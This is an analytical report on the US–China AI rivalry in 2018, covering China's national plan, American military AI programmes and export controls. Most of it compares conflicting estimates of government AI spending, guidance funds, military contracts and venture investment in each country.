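# The US–China competition in artificial intelligence in 2018: where each country led and what the rivalry implies for safety

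## The contest in 2018 and the two meanings of safety

In 2018 the United States and China were the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI). The Chinese government had published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. During 2018 the US government set up military AI programmes and a commission on AI, and gained new powers to control exports. Officials, investors and researchers argued over which country was ahead.

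They also argued over whether rivalry reduces safety margins. A developer's safety margin is the time, testing and redundancy it keeps between what a system can do and what it lets the system do, and a developer in a hurry may cut into it. People often confused this question with the question of who led, but a country can be careful or reckless whether it is ahead or behind. The word "race" added to the confusion. In the sense that matters for safety, a race is a contest in which being first is worth so much that competitors may accept more risk to gain speed. Not every contest is like that, and some researchers have dismissed the US–China race as a fiction.

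### What AI meant in 2018

AI research dates from 1956, but *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a Congressional Research Service report, attributes the boom of the 2010s to large data sets, better machine learning methods and faster processors, all of which arrived around 2010. In machine learning, the computer derives a statistical procedure from examples supplied by programmers, who do not write out the rules for the task.

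The most successful variety was deep learning, which uses artificial neural networks. These are layers of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers. During training, the computer compares the network's output with the right answer, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large set of examples. Much of this arithmetic can run in parallel, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for handling images. By 2018 Google had also built its own chips specifically for neural networks.

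The best image-recognition systems made errors on 2.5% of pictures, against about 5% for people, but they could not drive a car or translate a letter. The Congressional Research Service classed every AI system of the time as "narrow" and reported that experts generally thought human-level ability across a broad range of tasks was many decades away. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2018), said that machine-learning systems needed large amounts of good data, did not adapt when conditions changed, came with few guarantees of performance and could not explain their results.

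Analysts compared countries by what goes into AI systems. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), a study for Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, used four inputs: chips, data, research talent and companies.

Chips limit how much training a laboratory can do in a given time. One Microsoft researcher estimated that a speech-recognition project would have taken four years longer without GPUs. Ding thought chip-making might be the hardest part of China's ambitions because it has high initial costs and a long development cycle.

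Observers gave China the advantage in data more often than in any other input, since its internet companies served an enormous home market under fairly loose privacy rules. Ding qualified this view: restrictions on moving data across borders reserved Chinese users' data for Chinese firms, but also made it harder to pool data with anyone abroad. In January 2018, the Chinese government also issued a privacy standard that one American analyst judged stricter than the European Union's.

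Researchers improve the algorithms, and companies fund much of the work and turn it into products, which bring in more data. There was no agreed way to weigh the four inputs, and AI experts surveyed on how much each one drives progress gave widely varying answers. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, considered data decisive and concluded that China was best placed. Someone who considered chips decisive would have concluded that the United States was.

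### China's plan and its "national team"

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Within two weeks, Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) had translated the whole text into English in *Full Translation*. The plan described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and set goals in three steps.

| By | Intended standing | Core AI industry | Related industries |
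|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, and a world lead in some technologies | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the world's primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

At the exchange rate Ding used, the core-industry targets came to about $22.5 billion, $60 billion and $151 billion in gross output, which counts sales to other industries as well as to final buyers. Ding compared them with a market-research firm's estimate of about 15 billion yuan for 2017, which made the 2020 target a tenfold increase in three years. That comparison assumes that the State Council and the firm were counting the same things, but the boundary between "core" and "related" industries was unclear. Whether China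 met a target would therefore depend a good deal on who classified the industries.

China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan acknowledged that the country lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, lacked high-end chips, and had far less top talent than it needed. It also called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development and, by 2025, a first set of AI laws and ethical norms along with some capacity to assess and control AI systems. It gave little detail on how these safety measures would work.

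Ding argued that China's AI effort predated the plan and was not centrally commanded, contrary to much American commentary. The city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan, and several ministries had already issued their own plans and were competing for authority over the field. An important prompt came from abroad in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Two professors who advised on the plan called this a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials.

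The government also assigned areas of AI to particular companies. On 15 November 2017, according to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, the Ministry of Science and Technology announced a first batch of national "open innovation platforms". It assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to the online retailer Alibaba, medical imaging to the games and messaging company Tencent, and speech to the voice-technology firm iFlytek. The group became known as the "national team", a nickname from Meng and Dai's *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI ‘national team’*.

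A platform in this sense was something smaller firms could build on. DigiChina's *Drafting China’s National AI Team for Governance* explains that the government hoped in return for easier agreement on technical standards. The ministry added SenseTime, a computer-vision company, in 2018. Ding saw a drawback in official backing, which might, for example, give Tencent wider access to hospital data but weaken competition in medical imaging.

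### What the American government did in 2018

The United States acted piecemeal, mostly through the military, and analysts were still calling for a national strategy. On 27 June Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed a memo creating the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. According to GovAI's *JAIC*, which summarises the memo, the centre was meant to speed up the delivery of AI tools to the armed forces and co-ordinate the Pentagon's scattered projects. The Congressional Research Service put its budget at $1.75 billion over six years. The individual services kept authority over projects under $15 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). In the same article, a defence analyst likened China's approach to AI to the American moon programme.

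DARPA followed on 7 September with AI Next, a campaign to build machines that can adapt to new situations and reason about context. The agency announced more than $2 billion over several years for new and existing programmes. Its director described a five-year plan of "almost $2 billion" that covered all the agency's AI investments, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*. The $2 billion figure therefore overstates the new money. Some of the funding was for safety in the engineering sense, since the research topics included the robustness and reliability of AI systems.

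President Trump signed the annual defence bill on 13 August, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New “Commission on AI”* (2018). One section created the 15-member National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. AIwire's *U.S. Moves to Get AI House in Order* (2019) reports that the commission had $10 million and that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. Congress asked it to study how the United States could keep its technological advantage, and also the risks and ethics of military AI. The commission did not begin work until spring 2019 and issued an initial report that July, according to NSCAI's *Final Report*.

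The same bill contained the Export Control Reform Act, which authorised the Commerce Department to control exports of "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. LexBlog's *Plugging the Gaps on Transfers of U.S. Sensitive Emerging Technology* (2018) notes that once the department identifies such a technology, it must at least require a licence for sales to countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

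Identifying the technologies was the hard part. On 19 November the department published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), which imposed no new controls but asked the public for comments by 19 December. The AI entries covered most of the field, including neural networks, computer vision, speech processing, machine translation, planning and AI chips. Officials also had to consider whether controls would slow the development of these technologies in the United States, a real worry because so much of the work was commercial.

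### Accidents and loss of control

In these debates, "safety" meant either reducing accident risk or preventing loss of control. Accident risk is the risk that a deployed system will fail in ordinary use and cause harm, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Loss of control means that very capable AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them.

AI accidents were a real problem in 2018. The Congressional Research Service described an experiment in which researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the change, but a computer labelled the animal a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Systems could also fail without deliberate tampering when they were used in a new setting. A program that had learned to read from formal texts such as Wikipedia articles could not make sense of Twitter posts. A military that moves a civilian system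 onto a battlefield risks the same kind of failure with worse results.

No AI system in 2018 was capable enough to cause a loss of control. People discussed that risk in connection with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across a broad range of tasks, which most experts thought was decades away. Some Chinese writers took the risk seriously. Ding pointed to a November 2017 book in which researchers at Tencent and a government institute discussed the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines from a 2017 conference in California, and called for "controlling spells" for AI. But only one of the more than 150 people at that conference worked at a Chinese institution at the time.

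The Congressional Research Service warned that faster combat could make a "loss of system control" more destructive. The phrase can mislead, because it refers to operators losing control of a particular weapon. That may be grave, but it is closer to an accident than to AI systems that nobody can stop.

Competition may affect the risks of accidents and of loss of control differently. A company that sells a dangerous car can expect lawsuits and lost customers, so rivalry may push it towards caution as well as haste. Engineers and regulators can also learn from accident records. Loss of control could harm everyone, including people who had no part in the contest, and there might be no chance to learn from the first failure. A good accident record is therefore weak evidence about this larger danger. To assess that danger, researchers in 2018 had to rely mostly on argument and models.

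### States and companies

States and companies were also in different races. States compete for military and economic power, with no authority above them to set common rules. Companies compete for customers and investment, usually under governments that can impose the same safety standard on all of them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned that without regulation there could be "a commercial race to the bottom", in which firms must choose between social responsibility and market success.

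The worry about states mostly concerned weapons. Some experts told the Congressional Research Service that China's wish to be first with military AI might make its systems less safe, because it would probably accept more risk. They offered no comparison of accident rates to support this forecast. They thought it would be unethical for the American military to lower its own standards under time pressure, and that a slower approach might produce more capable systems in the long run. In conversations reported in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, a Chinese official also worried about military AI, fearing that it would make states readier to attack each other because fewer of their own soldiers would be at risk.

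The race between companies and the race between governments overlapped only partly. The Chinese government recruited Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent for a national project, but they remained private companies with foreign shareholders. The South African group Naspers held about a third of Tencent, and Yahoo held 15% of Alibaba. American firms were competing with each other and would have hurried even if China had had no AI industry. So evidence about haste among carmakers in California, for example, is relevant to the race between companies but much less useful for predicting how two governments would behave.

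### Why "who led" depends on the measure

Which country was ahead in AI depended on the measure. In 2017, Chinese start-ups received 48% of the money invested in AI start-ups worldwide, while American ones received 38%. That is why many people heard that China had overtaken the United States. But Ding examined 79 takeovers of AI companies from 2012 to July 2017 and found that American companies had made 66 of them and Chinese companies three. The United States also had 42% of the world's AI companies, compared with China's 23%.

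These figures are consistent with each other. A few very large investments can raise a country's total for a year, whereas a count of companies gives a giant and a three-person start-up the same weight. The takeover count also covers several years and measures who was buying companies rather than who was raising money. None of these figures measures how well the AI systems worked.

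## Government budgets: what each state spent on AI research

On 26 July 2018, Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, told an audience in Washington that China had spent an estimated $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. Pawlyk (2018), in *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence*, described the speech as a grim picture. Jamieson did not publish the method behind either number.

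Jamieson's wording was less specific than many later accounts of it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, she spoke of "total spending for artificial intelligence systems", which could include purchases by Chinese companies, and did not mention research or the state budget. She also described a Chinese AI industry with $150 billion "in cash", although the 2017 plan had set roughly that figure as a target for the industry's gross output in 2030. In July 2019 two commentators in The Hill compared the $70 billion with the Pentagon's budget for AI research, and MIT Technology Review reported that people in Washington were treating it as a projection of Chinese government spending.

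Gregory Allen, who wrote the CNAS study of China's AI strategy, said in February 2019 that China did not disclose its national and local spending on AI, but that the total was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". As evidence, he said that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, about $14.7 billion.

### An estimate from Chinese accounts

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) used Chinese documents to estimate how much China's government spent on AI research and development (R&D). They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Their estimate covers basic research, applied research and experimental development, but not purchases of finished systems.

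The Chinese budget has no line for AI, so Acharya and Arnold started from the finance ministry's 2018 totals for each kind of research. For each kind, they found a large programme whose projects they could examine, estimated what share of it was AI, and assumed that the same share held for all the money in the category.

The ministry reported 64.9 billion yuan for basic research. To estimate AI's share, Acharya and Arnold used the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of basic research, as a proxy. A search of its 2018 grants for phrases like "machine learning" and "computer vision" found 1,268 grants worth $118 million, or 3.1% of its grant money. In the foundation's own accounts for its main programme, the share was 1.2% for AI alone and 3.2% for AI and automation together. They settled on an estimate of 1–3%.

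Spending on applied research and development was much larger, at 371.8 billion yuan. For this category, they used the National Key R&D Programmes, which pay universities, institutes and companies to solve practical problems. They reviewed 40 funding calls containing 594 sub-projects and counted the AI ones by two standards. The strict standard required a description to mention AI, intelligent systems or a recognised AI method, and 22 sub-projects qualified. The generous standard also accepted words such as "smart", "robot" and "autonomous", and 85 qualified.

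The calls did not give a budget for each sub-project, so Acharya and Arnold assumed that the sub-projects within a programme shared its money equally. This put AI at 3% of the funds on the strict standard and 13% on the generous one. They lowered the upper figure to 10% because many of the extra projects probably spent heavily on robots and infrastructure and little on AI.

Military spending on research was harder to estimate, since China does not publish a defence R&D budget. The finance ministry's total for science and technology included 308.8 billion yuan with no stated purpose. For their estimate, Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it was military, though they thought this highly unlikely. They also assumed, based on an earlier study of 2011 spending, that 60% of it, or about 185 billion yuan, went to R&D. They had no evidence on how the armed forces divided this R&D money among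 technologies, so they assumed that AI received 1–10%, much as in the civilian programmes.

The arithmetic is simple enough to redo:

| Kind of research | Total, 2018 (billion yuan) | Assumed AI share | AI spending (billion yuan) | In dollars, at 6.9 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.6–1.9 | $0.1–0.3 billion |
| Applied and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11.2–37.2 | $1.6–5.4 billion |
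| All civilian | 436.7 | | 11.8–39.1 | $1.7–5.7 billion |
| Defence, if all unassigned money was military | 185 | 1–10% | 1.9–18.5 | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| Everything | | | 13.7–57.7 | $2.0–8.4 billion |

The total depends most on the share of applied research and development counted as AI. Raising that share from 3% to 10% adds 26 billion yuan, or $3.8 billion. Moving from the low to the high AI share adds $2.4 billion for defence and only $0.2 billion for basic research. About three-fifths of the gap between the lowest and highest totals therefore comes from one judgement, roughly whether a smart factory counts as AI. The evidence for that judgement is thin, because the calls that Acharya and Arnold reviewed covered 13.6 billion yuan, less than 4% of the spending to which they applied the result. Those calls ran from October 2018 to August 2019.

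They knew this, and asked readers to rely only on the figures' order of magnitude. They had low to moderate confidence that China had spent "a few billion dollars" on AI R&D in 2018, but were more confident in ruling out tens of billions. China's reported public R&D spending in all fields, excluding the unassigned money, was $63.3 billion, which is less than Jamieson's $70 billion figure for AI. Spending even $20 billion on AI would have taken nearly a third of that total, with the rest having to cover medicine, energy, aircraft and every other field.

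On these figures, basic research received only about a twentieth of the civilian AI money, a small share for a country that had named basic theory as a weakness in its own plan.

### A second count of the same programmes

Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) examined the same programmes in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the US government. They had the narrower aim of finding Chinese spending fairly comparable with the official American figure for non-defence AI research, and they found $138 million.

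| Programme, 2018 | Colvin and colleagues | Acharya and Arnold, as IDA restated their figures |
|---|---|---|
| National Natural Science Foundation | $32 million (1.0% of the money examined) | $18–54 million (1.1–3.2%) |
| National Key R&D Programmes | $24 million (0.7%) | $62–267 million (3–13%) |
| AI "megaproject" | $82 million | $131 million |
| Total | $138 million | $211–452 million |

The two teams roughly agreed on AI spending by the science foundation but disagreed on the key programmes. Colvin and colleagues examined about 60% more key-programme funding yet found much less AI spending, mainly because they used the US government's system for classifying computing research. That system puts each project in only one of 11 categories, so a robot that uses machine vision counts as robotics rather than AI, and a smart city counts as a networked physical system. When the IDA team searched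 the key programmes for AI-related words, they found 61 projects, but only 11, worth 162 million yuan, were mainly AI. Another 33, worth 610 million yuan, belonged in other categories.

That is a good reason to distrust keyword counts, but it also means that the IDA figure of $138 million leaves out any AI work inside a robotics or data project. The team called it a lower bound. The figure also includes money from the megaproject, a state programme aimed at breakthroughs in AI, which had a budget of 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks. The IDA team judged ten of the tasks to be AI and assumed that all 16 received equal amounts. They also took the budget to cover the projects' whole duration, so more than half of the $138 million is not a figure for one year.

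If the CSET calculation uses 0.7% instead of 3–10%, and 1% for basic research, the civilian total falls to about $0.5 billion, which shows how much the definition of AI research matters. Colvin and colleagues refused to extrapolate in this way. The science foundation and the key programmes accounted for only about 10% of the roughly $60 billion that Chinese central and local governments spent on non-defence R&D, and they were among the most open programmes. Both teams had also chosen programmes that they knew funded AI, so the AI share they found could be higher than the share elsewhere.

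Even for the open programmes, the spending figures were incomplete. Local governments sponsored some key programmes, but the documents did not list their contributions separately, and winners often had to add matching funds of unknown size. Chinese science-foundation grants could not pay senior researchers' salaries, whereas grants from the American equivalent could pay part of them. Colvin and colleagues concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the Chinese government's total spending on non-defence AI research. Their objections are strong reasons to doubt any precise figure, including the midpoint of the CSET range, but they do not support the claim of tens of billions, since a stricter definition lowers the estimate.

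### Guidance funds and their announced totals

The 100-billion-yuan commitments that Allen cited match the size of two funds announced in 2018, one by Tianjin in May and one by Shanghai in September. Tianjin's was much larger than its fund of the previous year. Such money usually passes through government guidance funds, which are state-backed funds that buy stakes in companies. A central or local government puts in some of the capital and invites private investors, state-owned companies and banks to supply the rest. To attract them, it often gives up part of its profit if the investments succeed. By the end of 2018 China had more than a thousand such funds, with combined targets of more than $1.7 trillion.

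A fund's announced total can mislead even when the fund is real, because it is a target that includes money from other investors, and the fund may take up to ten years to spend what it raises. Some targets were implausible from the start. One fund in Hubei province aimed to raise 1 trillion yuan, about a third of the province's 2016 GDP. Shanghai's AI fund began operating in August 2019 with a tenth of its intended capital.

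The label "AI" was also applied loosely. Tianjin's fund appeared to be mostly for robotics, and it reserved 30% of its capital for smart manufacturing. Companies can spend investments on marketing or rent as well as research. Funds also often preferred established firms and industrial parks to risky start-ups.

American commentators compared Tianjin's fund of about $15 billion with what the US government spent on AI research. Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) used this as their example of a misleading comparison in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*. The American figure was annual federal spending on research, while the Tianjin figure was a local government's aspiration that had no specified time period and wasn't limited to research.

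Acharya and Arnold made a rough estimate of what guidance funds might have put into AI in 2018:

1. They identified 48 funds that looked relevant to AI or other strategic technologies, with combined targets of $628 billion.
2. Chinese guidance funds as a whole had raised at most a third of their targets, which would leave these 48 with no more than $209 billion.
3. China's national chip fund, known as the "Big Fund", had invested about 20% of its capital a year, an unusually fast pace. At that rate the 48 funds would have invested about $40 billion.
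4. If 5–20% of this went to AI businesses, the result is $2–8 billion.

Although they chose generous assumptions at almost every step, their estimate is only about 0.3–1.3% of the announced $628 billion. Colvin and colleagues used a different method and set a ceiling of $6 billion, roughly the total venture investment in Chinese AI companies in 2018. Neither team counted the money as R&D. It resembles venture capital, so a comparison that includes it for China should also include American venture capital.

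Allen was therefore right that governments had announced commitments on that scale, but the commitments are poor evidence of what they spent.

### The American budget for comparison

The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* reported that the Trump administration's budget request for fiscal year 2020 (October 2019 to September 2020) included nearly $1 billion for non-defence AI research. The exact sum was $973.5 million, of which $654.4 million was for projects that the government classed mainly as AI and $319.1 million was for AI work within other categories, such as robotics. The $654.4 million covers the same kind of spending as IDA's $138 million for China, but it includes every civilian agency, whereas the Chinese figure includes only three programmes, so their ratio would not show how far ahead the United States was.

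Defence was the larger part of US spending. Acharya and Arnold cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon planned to spend $4 billion on AI and machine-learning R&D in fiscal 2020, up from about $1.4 billion the year before. The civilian request brought the total to about $5 billion, well within their range of $2.0–8.4 billion for China. They concluded that the Chinese government was probably not spending dramatically more than the US government.

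This comparison is only approximate. The Chinese figures cover calendar year 2018, while the American figures cover fiscal 2020, which began 21 months later. The choice of year matters a great deal because the Pentagon's AI research budget nearly tripled between fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2020, according to Bloomberg Government. The Chinese total also includes spending by provinces and cities, while the American total is federal only. Converting yuan at the market rate probably understates how much research the Chinese money paid for, since AI researchers trained in China earned much less than their Western counterparts.

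In November 2019, a month before the CSET estimate appeared, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said that China was investing more in AI than the United States. MIT Technology Review, by contrast, took the new estimate to suggest that the United States might be ahead in military AI spending, since most of the American budget went to defence while most of China's seemed to go to civilian research. The estimate is too rough to support that conclusion. If Chinese civilian spending was at the bottom of its range and defence spending at the top, the military would account for about three-fifths of China's total as well.

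### Contracts of the Chinese military

Better evidence on the Chinese military came from its purchases. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) collected more than 66,000 procurement notices that the People's Liberation Army and state-owned defence companies had published between April and November 2020. These included 18,354 public contracts for equipment, from toilet seats to combat drones. The researchers searched the contracts for 14 terms, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", and found 523 matches. They removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as contracts for military education that matched the word "learning", which left 343, or 1.9% of the equipment contracts.

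They then applied that percentage to the military's equipment budget of about $86 billion. According to CSET's summary, this meant the Chinese military probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. The visible contracts were worth far less. Only 205 of the 343 listed a price, and the average was $240,000. If the rest were similar, all 343 were worth about $82 million.

The extrapolation from $82 million to $1.6 billion assumes that AI's share of spending equals its share of contracts. Fedasiuk and colleagues reasonably regarded the estimate as a floor because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret. But the estimate also depends on which contracts are sampled. Among the five main service branches, about one in 20 public equipment contracts was related to AI, and applying that share to the same budget would give about $4.3 billion.

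Fedasiuk and colleagues combined their $1.6 billion estimate with the earlier CSET ceiling of $2.7 billion to suggest a range for annual Chinese military spending on AI. But their estimate was for equipment purchases in 2020, while the ceiling was for research in 2018. A military can pay for both, so in principle the two figures could be added together.

Fedasiuk and colleagues cited analyses that put the Pentagon's 2020 spending at $0.8–1.3 billion on AI, plus $1.7–3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. On this basis they judged the two militaries to be about level, which seems fair as a rough verdict. But the Pentagon figure for AI alone was a third or less of the $4 billion that Bloomberg Government had reported for fiscal 2020, which shows that differing definitions make spending hard to measure even where budgets are fairly open.

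The number of Chinese contracts seems to have grown since. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, studied 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, won by 1,560 organisations. That is about 119 a month, compared with 43 a month in the 2020 sample, though these counts don't measure how much money was involved. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes the military's requests for proposals, which include ways to detect American ships and submarines, recognise people by face or gait, and generate deepfakes.

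### Public money in 2025 and 2026

American public spending on AI has risen since 2018. According to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, the federal government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI R&D in fiscal 2025, more than three times the fiscal 2020 request. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended $16 billion for that year.

Federal contracts have grown faster. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, found 1,743 new contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under them, or about $2.8 billion a year. The contracts could eventually be worth up to $91.8 billion, with the Defense Department accounting for 98.9% of that, but agencies may never order that much. The count will also miss some AI systems whose contract descriptions don't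 mention AI, and include some contracts where AI is a minor part.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists a total of about $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024. This total overlaps with the other two figures, so adding all three would count some of the money more than once.

The recent Chinese figures are larger but mostly describe investment and construction. Bank of America forecast that China's capital spending on AI, which covers things like data centres and chips, would reach $84–98 billion in 2025, with $56 billion of it from government, according to Tech Wire Asia (2025). Research cannot make up most of that spending, because Manufacturing Business Technology's *The AI Race* put China's 2025 R&D budget for all fields at $55 billion. The R&D figure probably covers only the central government, since the national total was already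 higher in 2018.

China also launched a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan in 2025. In 2026 the authorities were reportedly considering a plan to put about 2 trillion yuan into data centres over five years, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. The plan was unfinished, and the history of guidance funds is a reason not to count the money until it is spent.

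Guidance funds may have mattered more than the 2019 estimates implied. Stanford HAI reports that they put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly, that is about $7.7 billion a year, near the top of the CSET range for 2018. But the funds multiplied only in the mid-2010s. If nearly all the investment came after 2014, the average would be about $20 billion a year, well above what either CSET or IDA thought possible for 2018. Stanford's estimate may count a wider set of firms, and it covers investment in whole companies, not just their research. Even so, it weakens the case that the funds were mostly empty announcements.

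Some of this state money now goes to developers of leading models. In May 2026 the Big Fund, whose pace of investment Acharya and Arnold used in their calculation, was leading the first outside investment round in the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to Digital Today.

Recorded Future, a security-intelligence company, judged in 2025 that China's government-led funding for AI probably exceeded that of the American federal and state governments combined. This is plausible if the total includes data centres and stakes in companies. The comparison is less clear for research alone, because none of these newer Chinese figures separates R&D from other spending, as Acharya and Arnold tried to do for 2018.

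## Investment records: which country's AI companies raised more

China's best claim to have overtaken the United States was in private investment, the money that companies raise from investors in exchange for shares. Chinese companies received 48% of the world's AI start-up funding in 2017, according to CB Insights, an American firm that keeps a database of such deals. The world total was $15.2 billion, according to MIT Technology Review's *China's AI startups scored more funding than America's last year*, so Chinese start-ups raised about $7.3 billion and American ones about $5.8 billion. It was the first time that Chinese start-ups had raised more than American ones.

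CB Insights also found that China had only 9% of the world's deals, compared with 50% for the United States. The average Chinese deal must have been about seven times as large as the average American one.

### How a deal database works

Firms such as CB Insights, Crunchbase and PitchBook collect reports of funding rounds, in which a company sells shares to one or more investors. CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*, an online tool that uses Crunchbase data, classifies a company as an AI company if its business description contains AI keywords, if Crunchbase tags it as one (Crunchbase relies on user submissions), or if it has published AI research or filed an AI patent. CSET assigns both companies and investors to the country of their headquarters, so a San Francisco fund counts as American even if most of its money is Chinese.

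Under rules like these, either all or none of the money a company raises counts as AI investment, which can change the totals a lot. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) used PitchBook data to put Chinese AI venture investment in 2024 at $11.0 billion. Its list of the largest AI deals includes $1.5 billion for Avatr, which makes electric cars. In a January 2017 note that AI Impacts quotes, CB Insights included companies that applied AI to advertising or finance but left out robotics companies that mainly made hardware.

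Many companies never publish what they raised. CSET fills these gaps with the median for rounds at a similar stage in the same country and year. *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, written by CSET's Zachary Arnold for Brookings, gives totals for 2019 with and without these estimates. Including them raises the American total from $25.2 billion to $47.5 billion, but the Chinese total only from $5.4 billion to $7.2 billion. The American total therefore goes from 4.6 times the Chinese total to 6.6 times, and much of that lead depends on estimates of undisclosed deals.

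### The rival totals

Several other organisations published figures for the same period as CB Insights. *Chinese AI Startups Overtake American Peers for Venture Capital Investments* (2018), by the technology-market firm ABI Research, also put China first in 2017, but ABI Research's *China’s AI Ambition Gets A Reality Check* (2019) put the United States back in first place a year later. China Banking News' *China Accounts for 70% of Global Artificial Intelligence Funding* reported figures from Tsinghua University in Beijing that gave China a much larger lead. Ding cited two earlier Chinese counts that put the United States ahead, one by the Wuzhen Institute, a think tank, and one by Tencent and the start-up database IT Juzi.

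| Who counted | Period | China ($ billion) | United States ($ billion) | Chinese deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuzhen Institute | 2012–2016 | 2.6 | 17.2 | |
| Tencent and IT Juzi | Unclear, published 2017 | 9.6 | 14.8 | |
| CB Insights | 2017 | 7.3 (48% of world) | 5.8 (38%) | 9% of world |
| ABI Research | 2017 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 19, against 155 American |
| Tsinghua University | 2017 | 27.7 (70%) | 11.8 at most | 369 of 1,208 |
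| ABI Research | 2018 | 7.4 | 9.7 (52.3%) | |
| CSET, at Brookings | 2019 | 5.4 | 25.2 (64%) | 297, against 1,412 American |

The American figure in the Tsinghua row is the $39.5 billion world total minus China's share. Ding's $17.2 billion for the United States may be a slip, since his source, an Economist article, had $17.9 billion, but the difference is too small to matter here.

Differences in the dates covered explain some of the disagreement. The Wuzhen Institute's count stopped in 2016, just before the Chinese boom peaked. *AI Financing Is Seven Times Higher in US Than China* (Gao, 2017) reported the institute's longer series, in which Chinese companies raised $2.76 billion from 2001 to 2016 and American ones $20.7 billion. Almost 94% of the Chinese money had come in the last three years. Two years later, KrASIA's *Chinese think tank highlights the country’s AI strength* reported the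 institute's running totals as $27.6 billion and $37.4 billion. If the institute used the same list of companies both times, Chinese companies raised about $25 billion in 2017 and 2018 together, and American ones about $17 billion. People often quoted the Wuzhen figures as evidence of an American lead, but the later figures were consistent with those from CB Insights.

The lists of companies probably differed, though, both between years and between organisations. Tencent and IT Juzi counted 2,542 AI companies worldwide in June 2017, according to the World Economic Forum's *China or America*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body, counted 5,159 in September 2018, and the Wuzhen Institute counted 15,916 for 2018. AI was growing quickly, but the number of companies can't have grown sixfold in a year and a half.

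Coverage also seems to have differed by country. Tencent and IT Juzi counted more than three times as much investment in China as the Wuzhen Institute did in its series to 2016, but over a quarter less in the United States. Ding could not establish which years their totals covered. The chip-company figures in their report appeared to include everything a company had raised since its launch. If the totals did too, they are comparable with the longer Wuzhen series. IT Juzi is a Chinese database, and it may have recorded more Chinese deals and fewer American ones than the Wuzhen Institute did.

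The Tsinghua total, nearly four times CB Insights' figure for the same country and year, is the hardest to accept. The same Tsinghua report put the size of China's whole AI industry in 2017 at 23.7 billion yuan, or about $3.5 billion, according to China IP News' *China Busiest in Mapping AI Patents*. By these figures, investors put eight times the industry's size into it in one year. A more likely explanation than a bubble is that the funding total included large internet companies that used AI, while the industry figure counted only AI products. The size of the deals fits this explanation. South China Morning Post's *China’s AI industry gets the most funding* gives the report's figures for Beijing, where companies raised more than 250 billion yuan in some 450 deals between 2015 and early 2018, an average of roughly $80 million.

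Estimates for 2018 varied even more. Xinhua's *Financing for AI in China predicted to rise 70pct o-y in 2018* (2018) reported an estimate by Zero2IPO, a Chinese financial adviser, that AI funding in China would exceed 45 billion yuan, or about $6.5 billion, that year. As confirmation, the article cited other data showing that AI companies worldwide had raised $43.5 billion in the first half of the year. Yicai Global's *China Made Up 75% of World's AI Funding In 2018* (2019) attributed that figure to CAICT and put China's part of it at over $31 billion. By that count, China had raised almost five times as much in six months as Zero2IPO expected for the whole year. Yicai's headline also presented the half-year share as the share for all of 2018.

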